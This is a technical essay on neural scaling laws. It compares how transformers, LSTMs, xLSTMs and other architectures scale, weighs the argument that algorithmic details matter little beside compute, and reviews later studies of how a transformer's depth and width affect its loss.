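An architecture that lowers the scaling line without changing its slope saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while one that makes the line steeper saves a larger fraction as training runs grow.

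Suppose first that two architectures have the same exponent, p, and different offsets. The old one reaches a loss of a₁ × C^−p and the new one a₂ × C^−p. Let k be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the old architecture needs k times the compute to match the new one:

a₁ × (kC)^−p = a₂ × C^−p, and therefore k = (a₁/a₂)^(1/p).

C has dropped out, so the gain does not depend on scale. Now let the exponents be p₁ for the old architecture and p₂ for the new. The same steps give

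k = (a₁/a₂)^(1/p₁) × C^(p₂/p₁ − 1).

When p₂ is larger than p₁, k grows with C without limit. A small-scale test would then understate the advantage, and could even favor the old architecture. The derivation also holds for laws with a floor, as long as both architectures have the same floor and the loss in the formula is the part above it.

The transformer's gain over the LSTM can grow with scale even when their exponents are equal, if the LSTM's limited effective context gives it a higher floor. The constant gap of 0.17 nats in the illustration would act like such a floor. Under the reanalyzed Chinchilla law, whose floor is 1.82 nats, the LSTM would need about 2.4 times the transformer's compute to match a transformer loss of 3.0 nats, and about 12 times to match 2.3. Once the transformer came within 0.17 nats of its own floor, no amount of compute would let the LSTM catch up. These numbers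 are rough, since the Chinchilla floor does not apply directly to the 2020 losses.

### Evidence for a shared exponent

In the earliest large study of the question, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They used subsets of each training set, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model at each size. The error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 depending on the task. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error on a task but did not appear to increase the exponent.

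That study grew the data, not the compute, and its translation model was built from LSTMs with an attention layer, so it does not settle how a full transformer compares with an LSTM. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to a direct comparison. They trained three translation models of about 300 million parameters each. One was a transformer with an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Another kept the transformer encoder but had an LSTM as its decoder. The remaining one was a transformer with only a decoder, like OpenAI's GPT models. For each model they fitted

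L(D) = α × (1/D + c)^p,

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and c reflects the limited capacity of the model. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three. The constant α was 1.97 for the standard transformer and 2.01 for the LSTM hybrid. While data is the limit, the hybrid therefore needs (2.01/1.97)^(1/0.285), or about 1.08, times the data to match the transformer, whatever the target loss. Bansal and colleagues concluded that developers can make up for a slightly worse architecture with more data, and can choose between architectures on grounds such as computing cost.

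This conclusion applies only while data is the main limit, which requires D to be well below 1/c, or about 18 million sentence pairs for the transformer and 13 million for the hybrid. The experiments went up to 512 million pairs, where capacity is the main limit. There the fits level off at 0.87 nats for the transformer and 0.97 for the hybrid, a 12 percent gap that more data cannot close at this model size.

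The sentences were also short. The largest dataset had 27.6 billion tokens, or about 54 per pair, which means few examples could have been long enough to reach the positions where the 2020 LSTMs stopped improving. Given the 2020 results for early tokens, a match on single sentences is expected. Bansal and colleagues warned that the finding might not extend to very different architectures.

If the exponent reflects the structure of the data, any architecture that can learn that structure should have the same exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives this idea some support by predicting, from measurable statistics of the text, how fast the loss of GPT-2-style transformers falls when data is the limiting factor. But an LSTM that cannot use distant words would not learn the same structure, so this theory does not imply that its exponent must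 match.

### Evidence for different exponents

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared LSTMs and transformers on recorded speech and found different exponents. At Amazon Alexa, they used 23,000 hours of voice commands, converted into 100 lists of sound features per second. At each step, the models had to reproduce the latest list and predict the next nine. Each architecture kept a fixed aspect ratio, chosen because it had worked best for that architecture in preliminary tests. When compute was used optimally, the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The same floor fitted both, so Droppo and Elibol suggested that it is a property of the data and not of the model.

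At small sizes the LSTMs did better, but the trends favor transformers as models grow. Halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and 34 times as much with transformers. In the formula for k, the ratio of the exponents is 1.18, so the transformer's gain grows as C^0.18, or by a factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute and 12 for a millionfold increase.

The difference of 0.03 between the exponents is small and should be treated with caution, since Droppo and Elibol gave no margins of error and both exponents depend on the estimate of the floor. They also measured loss as the sum of absolute errors in the predicted sound features, which is different from the loss used for language models. Gundlach and colleagues later scaled up both architectures on text and also found that the advantage of transformers grows with compute.

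Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures, none of them an LSTM, in models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model for the same number of steps on the same web text, then fitted a straight line to performance against compute for each architecture. The slopes can be used to rank the architectures but are not comparable with the exponents of the 2020 laws. The table shows five of the ten architectures.

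| Architecture | Loss at "base" size | Loss at "large" size | Compute at "large" size, relative to the transformer | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer | 1.91 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Performer | 2.23 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.66 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

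The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs compute only in proportion to the length of the text. At small sizes it did much worse than the standard transformer, and it improved less as it grew. The mixture of softmaxes changes only the transformer's last step, which computes its probabilities. It had a lower loss than the standard transformer at every size Tay and colleagues tried, but a smaller slope. They stressed that the standard transformer had the best slope, even though other designs had a lower loss at particular sizes.

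Each of these slopes rests on only a handful of model sizes, so some deserve little weight. The Switch Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, had a lower loss than the standard transformer at the "large" size with a third less compute. Its slope is low because its loss rose from 1.56 to 1.62 at the next size, and Tay and colleagues said they had scaled that model badly. The broader pattern is more convincing. Designs that changed the transformer only slightly, such as those with a different feed-forward part or final step, had slopes fairly close to the original's, while those that replaced attention with convolutions or with the Performer's approximation had much smaller slopes.

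This pattern suggests a way to reconcile most of the evidence. Minor changes to a network seem to shift the offset, while changes to how it brings in information from earlier tokens can alter how it scales if the task contains enough long-range information. The speech results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because Droppo and Elibol did not break down the loss by position.

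### Modern recurrent networks

A transformer accesses earlier tokens directly through attention layers that compare every token with all those before it. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent network's computation grows only in proportion to the length. This difference gave developers a reason to improve recurrent designs as they moved to longer contexts.

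The xLSTM is a successor to the LSTM. Its layers keep their memory in a table of numbers instead of a single list, though the memory still has a fixed size. They can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, whereas the LSTM had to process them in order. Like a transformer, the model alternates these layers with feed-forward ones.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared the xLSTM with transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2. Their 672 training runs covered models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, mostly with contexts of 8,192 tokens. They counted all the compute used by attention, because the usual estimate of 6ND would have left out the main difference between the architectures. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude.

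They suggest that the xLSTM did better because its layers needed less compute, not because it learned more per parameter. When each model had the best size for its compute budget, the losses of both architectures fell close to a single line when plotted against the number of parameters. The LSTMs of 2020 did worse than transformers of the same size, but by this measure the xLSTM did not. The same compute budget could therefore train a larger xLSTM on a similar number of tokens.

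The formula for attention's share of compute, context length / (12 × width), gives a rough estimate of how large this advantage can be. At 8,192 tokens and a width of 2,048, attention adds about a third to a transformer's compute. If the xLSTM's own memory required no compute, it could have a third more parameters for the same total compute, which by L(N) would lower the loss by about 2 percent. At the same context length and a width of 8,192, attention adds only 8 percent. On this account, the advantage should shrink as models get wider and grow as contexts get longer. Beck and colleagues found that as context length increased from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer size for a given compute budget fell, while the best xLSTM size stayed about the same.

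This also helps explain why the Performer did so badly in 2022, even though its compute also grew in proportion to context length. At the "large" size it used only 4 percent less compute than the standard transformer, so its more efficient attention saved almost nothing to offset its higher loss.

The xLSTM result warrants caution. Several of its authors work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from their own 7-billion-parameter model. A recipe tuned for transformers might narrow the gap. The study also compared the xLSTM with a plain transformer that uses all its parameters for every token, not with designs like the Switch Transformer.

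Average loss is a poor test of the old weakness in retrieving information from far back in the context. Beck and colleagues packed documents together to fill each training sequence, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens could contain several web pages, and many tokens would have had only a short stretch of related text before them. A model could fail to retrieve a name or number from thousands of tokens earlier with very little increase in its average loss.

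The results of Tay and colleagues show that a lower average loss can go together with much worse retrieval. After pretraining, they tuned their models on several tasks, including SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage. Their smallest standard transformer, with 16 million parameters and a loss of 2.47, scored 73.6. The largest Performer, with 739 million parameters and a lower loss of 2.16, scored 30.8. The Performer compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size, as a recurrent network does. But it is an older and weaker design than the xLSTM, and its score does not show that the xLSTM would fail in the same way.

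A fixed-size memory limits exact recall in a way that better training cannot remove. A memory of M numbers with 16 bits each can distinguish at most 2^(16M) different preceding texts. If a text is long and unpredictable enough, it has more possible versions than that, so at least two of them must leave the memory in the same state, and the model cannot reproduce both. State-space models such as Mamba, another recent family of recurrent networks, have the same limit. How soon it matters in practice depends on the size of the memory and on how much of the text a task requires word for word. Hybrid models avoid the problem by using a few attention layers, which keep every token available, and recurrent layers, which need less compute, for the rest.

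## The argument that algorithmic details matter little

Kaplan and colleagues drew a fairly limited conclusion from their shape tests. Several prominent writers on AI hold a similar-sounding but much broader view, that clever methods matter little compared with compute and data. Inferring the broader view from the limited conclusion requires premises that the 2020 experiments did not test.

### What the 2020 paper concluded

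Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their summary that performance depends "very weakly" on choices such as depth versus width, "within reasonable limits". They made a stronger claim when comparing their results with EfficientNet, a 2019 method for enlarging image classifiers that specifies how depth and width should grow. For language models, they wrote, "the precise architectural hyperparameters are unimportant compared to the overall scale". (Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, while parameters are adjusted in training.) In context, that sentence is about depth and width. Their closing discussion is broader and reports a very weak dependence on "many architectural and optimization hyperparameters", though their main evidence on optimization was the comparison of learning rate schedules on one small model.

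Shape is unimportant "compared to the overall scale" across the range of sizes in the study, but less clearly so compared to a smaller change in scale. According to L(N), the loss falls by 47 percent between the two-layer model of width 128 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, while most changes of shape moved it by a few percent. A single doubling of N lowers the loss by only 5 percent, which is not much more than the effect of a poor shape.

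Kaplan and colleagues also compared the scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of most details of its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explains the scaling laws, as statistical mechanics derives the gas law from the motion of molecules. The analogy fits the form of the scaling laws better than it fits their constants. The gas law has one constant that is the same for every gas, whereas the constants in the scaling laws depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer and, as Kaplan and colleagues note, have no fundamental meaning. A new algorithm could change the offset of a scaling law without changing its form or exponent.

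An appendix lists caveats. The team had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the laws, so they found it hard to say when the laws could be trusted. They said they might have failed to tune two settings that could affect scaling: the size of the random numbers a model starts with, and momentum, which controls how much each adjustment carries over into later ones. They had not experimented with regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorizing its data) or with higher learning rates for short runs. They also did not know which of their results came from the structure of language and which were universal.

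### The "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, a co-author who guided the 2020 project and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has long held a broader view. He calls it the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, after a document he wrote around 2017. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he summed it up by saying that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" don't matter very much, and that only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions related to numerical stability.

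Amodei had not published the document when he described it in Patel's 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, and the lists he gave from memory in 2023 and 2026 differ. The 2023 list included "symmetries", meaning that an architecture must suit the structure of its data. He put the LSTM's inability to attend to its whole context under this heading, and said that it stops the compute from flowing. He also used numerical conditioning to explain why Adam, the optimizer in most of the 2020 runs, works better than plain gradient descent. He had forgotten the seventh item. The 2026 list has no separate entry for architecture, so the 2023 list allows algorithms a larger role. He also said in 2023 that with an LSTM "the slope would be different", which concedes more than a difference in offset would.

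Amodei traced the view to his work on speech recognition at Baidu, where he saw consistent patterns as he added layers to recurrent networks, trained them for longer and gave them more data. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same patterns in other tasks, including robotics and the video game Dota. These are recollections, but the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts that he is not misrepresenting his earlier position.

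### Other versions of the view

Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as the one in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who want a quicker improvement tend to build in human knowledge instead. This lesson is about which algorithms to prefer, so it hardly shows that the choice doesn't matter. A method that turns extra compute into better results is itself an algorithm, and the transformer is one example.

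Sutton himself is apparently not persuaded by language models. In 2026, Patel paraphrased his objection as being that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or special training environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. On this account, the missing piece is a learning algorithm. Amodei agreed that models need far more text than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

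Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, argued that the dataset, and "nothing else", determines a model's behavior. He had spent nearly a year training generative models at OpenAI and wrote that different networks trained on the same data end up behaving alike. His examples were image generators of different designs that produce the same images, but he gave no measurements.

*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) offers a mechanism for a milder version of this argument. Natural data contains a few patterns that explain a lot and very many that explain little, and their importance falls off as a power law. If networks learn the most important patterns first, and larger networks learn more patterns, the loss will follow a power law for any sufficiently expressive architecture. The essay adds that the exact coefficients also depend on the model, and that LSTMs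 scale worse than transformers while some newer designs scale better. Architecture therefore still affects how much compute is needed to reach a given loss.

This argument draws little on the 2020 shape tests. Sutton's essay and Amodei's document came before them, and Betker relied on his own training runs. In 2026, Amodei described the scaling laws as one example of what his hypothesis covers. He also helped guide the study, so his view and the paper are not independent evidence for each other. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) used the paper's loss curves as evidence that models would keep improving with size. But a footnote in the essay cites EfficientNet, which Kaplan and colleagues contrasted with their own result on shape, to show that settings such as width can make quite a difference.

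### From shape to algorithms in general

A reader who wants to derive the broader view from the shape tests needs something like this argument:

1. At a fixed number of parameters, changing a transformer's shape changes its loss by only a few percent.
2. A few percent of the loss is a small effect.
3. Shape is representative of algorithmic choices.
4. What holds at the model sizes of 2020 holds for larger models.

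Therefore, algorithmic details matter little beside scale.

The 2020 tests support the claim about model shape quite well, although *Gemstones* (2025) cites later studies that found a best aspect ratio or an advantage for deeper models. Whether a difference of a few percent in loss is small depends on the purpose. Under the 2020 scaling law, closing a 3 percent gap takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

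GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was an early test of whether the results extend to larger models. Its training took 3,640 petaflop-days, roughly 270 times the compute of a standard run for the study's largest models. The loss continued to fall much as the 2020 paper had predicted, with a fitted exponent of 0.048 in the formula that Gwern quotes. But OpenAI trained only one shape at each size in the GPT-3 series, so the result extended the trend in loss without testing whether shape, or any other detail, still made little difference. An improvement that helps more as compute grows, as switching from the LSTM to the transformer seems to, could have looked minor in 2020.

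### Three conclusions of different strength

The phrase "algorithmic details matter little" can mean several things, and the 2020 evidence supports some of them much better than others.

The most modest claim is that details do not change the trend within one family of models. A developer can train small transformers, fit a line and predict the loss of a large one, even if the large model's proportions are somewhat suboptimal. The shape tests support this claim for the sizes they covered, and it does not assume that other details behave like shape.

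A stronger claim is that details matter little within transformers generally. These details include normalization, position encoding, the optimizer and the rest of the training recipe, and the team never compared most of them. This claim therefore depends on the premise that shape is representative of the other details.

The strongest claim is that progress comes from compute and not from algorithms. Gwern describes a "computational view" in which "compute, not algorithms, are the critical factor". This is a claim about history, and it could be false even if no single detail mattered much, because small improvements add up. Suppose developers find 20 changes that each lower the loss by 1 percent, and that the effects multiply. Together they lower the loss by 18 percent. Under the 2020 law for compute, the original method would need

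0.99^(−20 × 20) ≈ 56

times the compute to match that, although each change alone is worth only about 22 percent more compute. To know how much algorithms contributed, one has to know how many improvements developers found and adopted, as well as the size of each one. A test of shapes at one moment cannot supply that number.

### What the experiments held fixed

The table shows how thoroughly Kaplan and colleagues varied the main choices.

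| Choice | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Layers, width, heads, feed-forward size | Varied them over wide ranges at fixed N |
| Learning rate schedule | Compared many on one model of 3 million parameters |
| Batch size | Varied it in some runs to find the most efficient size |
| Kind of network | Compared transformers with LSTMs and Universal Transformers |
| Optimizer | Used Adam, but Adafactor for models above 1 billion parameters, to save memory |
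| Attention mechanism | Used the same one in all the standard transformers |
| Tokenizer | Used one, with 50,257 tokens |
| Training text | Used WebText2 throughout, sometimes in smaller subsets |

The team changed the model size when it switched to Adafactor, so the switch was not a test of optimizers. It also did not compare different kinds of training text, so the study provides no evidence for or against the claim that the dataset decides everything.

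Shape is an unusual algorithmic choice. All the models in the shape tests performed the same operations on the same text, and differed only in how they divided their parameters among those operations. The team also started from a design that other researchers had refined. Moderate changes to a good design usually do little harm, but that doesn't show how much better or worse a different design would be. These experiments therefore can't support the premise that shape is representative of algorithmic choices.

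The same paper contains evidence against the premise. The LSTMs fell further behind the transformers than most of the badly shaped transformers did. (The Universal Transformers did not, so changes of architecture are not all important either.)

A larger budget would make up for an LSTM's deficit if its scaling curve differs from the transformer's only in offset, but a developer would still have to pay for the extra compute.

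### Defenses of the broader view

**Amodei's list already includes some algorithmic choices.** In 2023, Patel objected to Amodei that scaling up LSTMs would not have produced that year's models, so the hypothesis might understate algorithmic progress. Amodei pointed to the items on his list that cover architecture and optimization. Patel then suggested that better algorithms remove artificial hindrances rather than add power of their own, and Amodei said this was "a little" how he thought about it.

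*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) develops a similar idea in more detail, arguing that scaling succeeds only when none of five things holds training back: the objective, the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the computing infrastructure. Many optimizers do hold it back, including simple gradient descent with momentum, and the essay says scaling became possible when Adam arrived. This would explain why researchers took so long to discover scaling, even though anyone can try a somewhat bigger model.

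Saying that algorithmic improvements remove hindrances rather than add new powers makes the view more plausible, but it gives up much of the original claim. A change that halves the compute needed for a given loss saves just as much compute under either description. Defenders might also classify every successful improvement as a removed hindrance after the fact, in which case no result could count against their view.

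A testable version of the argument is that the main hindrances are now gone and the remaining gains are small. Amodei came close to this view in 2023. He thought another invention on the scale of the transformer was possible but would probably not speed up progress much, because progress was already so fast. Twofold or threefold efficiency gains each year would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the remaining gains are small, unless most of them came from a few large changes made some time ago.

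Betker claims that different models converge to the same result when they have "enough weights and training time". Gwern similarly wrote that "even RNNs probably would've worked" (RNNs are recurrent networks such as the LSTM) and that transformers seem to be mostly about efficiency. Both statements could be true even if algorithmic gains are very large. If one method reaches a certain loss with a tenth of the compute another needs, both still reach that loss eventually. Betker himself describes everything other than the dataset as a means of delivering compute efficiently. But a laboratory with a limited budget can reach lower losses with the more efficient method.

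Many laboratories look for algorithmic improvements and copy each other's, so they may be about equally efficient at any given time. The laboratory with the most compute would then tend to have the best model, and compute would predict progress well. Amodei mentioned in 2023 that others were looking for such improvements too.

This can be true without algorithms being unimportant. Suppose the loss depends on C × A, where A is the efficiency of the best known methods, and that the compute of leading training runs grows fourfold a year. If A grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, then algorithms account for

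log 2.1 / (log 4 + log 2.1) ≈ 35 percent

of the yearly growth in C × A, measured in logarithms. With the earlier estimate of 2.83, the share is 43 percent. In both cases a graph of loss against compute over the years would show a neat line, because A and C rise together. The line would also exaggerate what compute does by itself. Someone who raised C fourfold but kept the old methods would get only about 57 to 65 percent of the logarithmic gain that the line implies.

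**Compute drives the discovery of algorithms.** Gwern summed up the decade before 2020 by saying that "we built the compute, and the algorithms did come". He illustrates this by quoting Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who built a neural network with other graduate students at Berkeley in about 1981. They ran it on a real problem overnight and for one more day, but it didn't converge, so they went back to other methods. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics processor could do the same amount of computation in less than a millisecond. Norvig thought computing power was probably the biggest difference between then and the 2010s, though he also mentioned better activation functions and training methods.

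The story shows that without enough compute, researchers may not be able to tell which algorithms work. Algorithms could still be essential. According to Gwern, DeepMind valued compute as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms".

Other laboratories can also adopt a published method without repeating the experiments behind it, and each then needs less compute for the same result. Gwern's own forecast relied on such savings. He extrapolated that a model able to predict text as well as a person would have cost $10 trillion to train in 2020, then assumed that better hardware and algorithms would halve the cost every 16 months, to about $1 billion by 2038.

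## Later tests of whether model shape matters

The first premise of the argument is that changing a transformer's shape, at a fixed number of parameters, changes its loss by only a few percent. Researchers have since repeated the 2020 tests with better-tuned training, on other kinds of data and with measures other than loss. For language, most of them again found that a wide range of shapes gives close to the lowest loss. They also found that this range has limits, and that models with different shapes but similar losses can differ in their abilities and speed.

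### Compute wasted by a poor shape

For *Gemstones*, researchers at the University of Maryland and Columbia University trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072, and 3 to 80 layers. They trained every model on 350 billion tokens of the same text and saved a copy every 2 billion tokens. This let them directly measure the compute each shape needed to reach a given loss, whereas the 2020 paper had to convert differences in loss into compute.

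The worst shapes, which were very deep for their width, needed 40 to 55 percent more compute than the best ones to reach the same loss. The narrowest model in the suite has 80 layers of width 256, an aspect ratio of 3.2. Most other shapes needed no more than about 10 percent extra compute. Under the 2020 law for compute, 55 percent more compute lowers the loss by 2.2 percent, and 10 percent more lowers it by 0.5 percent. The direct measurement therefore agrees well with the 2020 graph.

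Apart from those extremes, deeper models did somewhat better for the same compute. Three of the models had about a billion parameters: one with 8 layers of width 2,560, one with 18 of width 1,792 and one with 36 of width 1,280. Their average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks rose with depth. Among the models with at least 500 million parameters, the deeper ones also had consistently lower losses on four collections of web text.

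Part of this advantage may come from how the team counted parameters. The 36-layer model has 12 percent more non-embedding parameters than the 8-layer one. According to L(N), that alone would lower the loss by about 0.9 percent. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models of 36 and 9 layers that both have 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters and use equal compute. The deeper model was consistently better. By the standard formula, the two models' aspect ratios would be about 42 and 340, so the 9-layer model is unusually shallow for its size.

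### A fair test for deep models

Each layer adds its output to a token's list of numbers, so small changes to many layers add up at each training step. A learning rate that suits a model with 2 layers may therefore be too high for one with 100. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Don't be lazy* that earlier shape studies had disadvantaged deep models in this way.

Their remedy is to shrink each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. In a model with L layers, the update becomes

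new list = old list + L^−α × (layer's output),

with matching changes to the learning rates, starting values and some other settings. Earlier work had proposed both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Dey and colleagues favor α = 1, which they call CompleteP, and a toy example shows why. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by two weights, and each training step changes both weights by an amount proportional to L^(α−1), which keeps the total change across all layers steady. The layer's output then changes in two ways. Changing one weight at a time has an effect of order

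L^−α × L^(α−1) = 1/L,

while the combined effect of changing both is of order

L^−α × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2).

The ratio of the combined effect to the separate ones is L^(α−1). With α = 1, this ratio does not depend on depth. With α = 0.5, it is 1/√L, so in a 100-layer model it is a tenth of its value in a single-layer model. Each layer then learns almost as if it were a linear function of its weights, which Dey and colleagues call lazy learning. As a result, the model makes poor use of its depth.

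They first tuned the settings on a 2-layer model and reused them for models with up to 128 layers. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate the same and the loss falling consistently as they added layers. The differences were smaller when they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with well-chosen batch sizes and regularization, but α = 1 still gave the lowest losses.

Then they repeated the 2020 shape tests at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. They trained models of the two smaller sizes on 200 tokens per parameter and those of the largest size on 20. For comparison they used µP, an older method that adjusts the settings for width but not for depth. The table shows how much higher the loss was for the deepest shape than for the best one.

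| N | Best shape (aspect ratio) | Deepest shape (aspect ratio) | Extra loss with µP | Extra loss with CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 × 512 (32) | 63 × 256 (4.1) | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 300 million | 24 × 1,024 (43) | 125 × 448 (3.6) | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 32 × 1,984 (62) | 179 × 832 (4.6) | 3.6% | 1.9% |

At the largest size, nearly half of the penalty for extreme depth disappeared when the training recipe was adjusted for depth. The range of good shapes also widened, with loss staying within 1 percent of the best down to an aspect ratio of 11.8 with CompleteP, compared with 38.7 with µP. This supports the premise that shape matters little, because the 2020 study's shared learning rate probably exaggerated the effect of shape.

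However, the same experiment weakens the broader argument. CompleteP, a change to the training recipe, saved 11.8 percent of the compute at the best shape and 34.4 percent at 179 layers, so its value depends on the model's shape. Tests that vary one feature at a time, as the 2020 tests did, cannot reveal this kind of gain.

Dey and colleagues also criticized the learning-rate rule in *Gemstones*, which divides the rate by the width and by the square root of the number of layers. They thought this rule held deep models back, and that this explained why the Gemstones team had favored shallow ones. Their objection applies to an earlier version of the paper, and the published version found an advantage for depth. If the rule does hold deep models back, that advantage is larger than the team measured.

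The compute savings reported for CompleteP depend on a scaling law that Dey and colleagues fitted to only three points, although the points span a 256-fold range of compute. The researchers did not train models larger than 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters.

### When extra layers stop helping

*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) offered a theory of why the optimum is flat and where the flat region ends. It measured a network's capacity by its separation rank, which describes how well the network can relate one half of its input to the other. The rank is the smallest number of terms that add up to the network's output, where each term is a function of one half multiplied by a function of the other. If the rank is 1, the network can only combine the halves by computing one result from each and multiplying the two.

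To make the mathematics tractable, Levine and colleagues removed the activation functions and normalization from the transformer. Each layer of this simplified network combines three copies of its input, so the number of input vectors that the network can combine at once roughly triples with every layer. The width limits how much of this growth the network can use. They proved that there are two regimes, separated by a threshold at log₃(width) layers:

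- With fewer layers than the threshold, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^L. A shallower network would need an enormous width to match a deeper one.
- With more layers, it grows only in proportion to width × L, so that extra layers and extra width do similar work.

In the second regime, quadrupling the number of layers at fixed N halves the width, so width × L only doubles. The proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four, apart from smaller terms, so they cannot rank two models of equal size unless one has more than 16 times as many layers as the other. The theory therefore allows a wide range of shapes to have similar losses but does not prove that they do. It also predicts that this range ends where the number of layers falls below the threshold.

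Levine and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters. They used a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings small. When they compared 6 layers with 12, 12 with 24 and 24 with 48, the deeper models had no advantage at small sizes but gained one as the models grew wider. Repeated runs of 11 of the models gave losses that matched to about the third digit, so these small gaps were probably real.

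The width at which a deeper model began to outperform a shallower one rose exponentially with the number of layers, as the theory predicts, but at a much lower rate. The theory implies that the width must triple for each additional useful layer, while in the experiments an increase of 5.7 percent was enough. At GPT-2's width of 1,600, the theoretical threshold is about 7 layers and the fitted one is 42. The results support the logarithmic relationship between depth and width, but the number of layers a real model should have can only be determined from experiments.

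The theory also failed to predict that very deep models would do worse than shallower ones at small sizes. Levine and colleagues did not settle why this happens, but concluded that a model can be too deep as well as too shallow. They pointed out that the 2020 data already showed signs that models could be too shallow. On the graph of loss against N, models with more than six layers fell on one curve, while those with six or fewer did worse until they were made deeper.

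### The best shape and how much it matters

Levine and colleagues' fit gives a best shape for every model size, so it can be compared with the best shapes that Dey and colleagues found five years later.

| N | Best tested by Dey and colleagues | Aspect ratio | Best by the fit of Levine and colleagues | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 × 512 | 32 | 20 × 460 | 23 |
| 300 million | 24 × 1,024 | 43 | 32 × 890 | 28 |
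| 1.5 billion | 32 × 1,984 | 62 | 43 × 1,700 | 39 |

In both studies, the best aspect ratio nearly doubles as N grows 30-fold. Levine and colleagues extrapolated their fit to the largest GPT-3 model and suggested 80 layers instead of the 96 OpenAI used. For the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, they suggested 60 layers instead of 40. These recommendations are speculative because the largest GPT-3 model is nearly 300 times bigger than any model in their experiments.

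Other researchers disagree about how the best ratio changes with size. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) again derives a constant ratio from the sum of a width term and a depth term, and reports that the GPT-3, Chinchilla and Pythia models have ratios close to this value. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each shape and found that the best ratio grows roughly as √N. A 30-fold increase in N would then multiply the best ratio by about 5.5. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory cannot show that a constant ratio makes the best use of compute.

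The loss changes little near the best aspect ratio, which helps explain this disagreement. If doubling the aspect ratio from its best value raises the total loss by less than 1 percent, ordinary variation between runs can easily shift the apparent optimum by a factor of two. For the same reason, a developer who follows the wrong rule ends up with only a slightly higher loss.

Small tests on other models are consistent with these results. *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) trained models of 6.2 million parameters on descriptions of three-dimensional shapes, and the final loss varied by only 0.015 between aspect ratios of 48 and 139. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) examined models that use only some of their parameters for each token. With total and active parameters held roughly fixed,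 an aspect ratio of about 42 gave a lower loss than either 10 or 136.

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reported a larger effect of shape than most other studies. Fahim and Karim trained 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and reported that beyond a certain depth, adding layers raises the loss. Their 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. Under L(N), the difference in size would account for only about a tenth of that gap. By the standard formula, the two models' aspect ratios would be roughly 45 and 130, and most other studies found much smaller differences in loss over that range.

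There are reasons to give this result less weight. Fahim and Karim estimate that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. The best model size would then grow as C^(0.12 + 2 × 0.34), or C^0.80, faster than in either the 2020 study or the Chinchilla study. A recipe that suits shallow models better could also produce such a gap, as the CompleteP experiments show. But those experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, and settling the matter would require a similar test at 7 billion.

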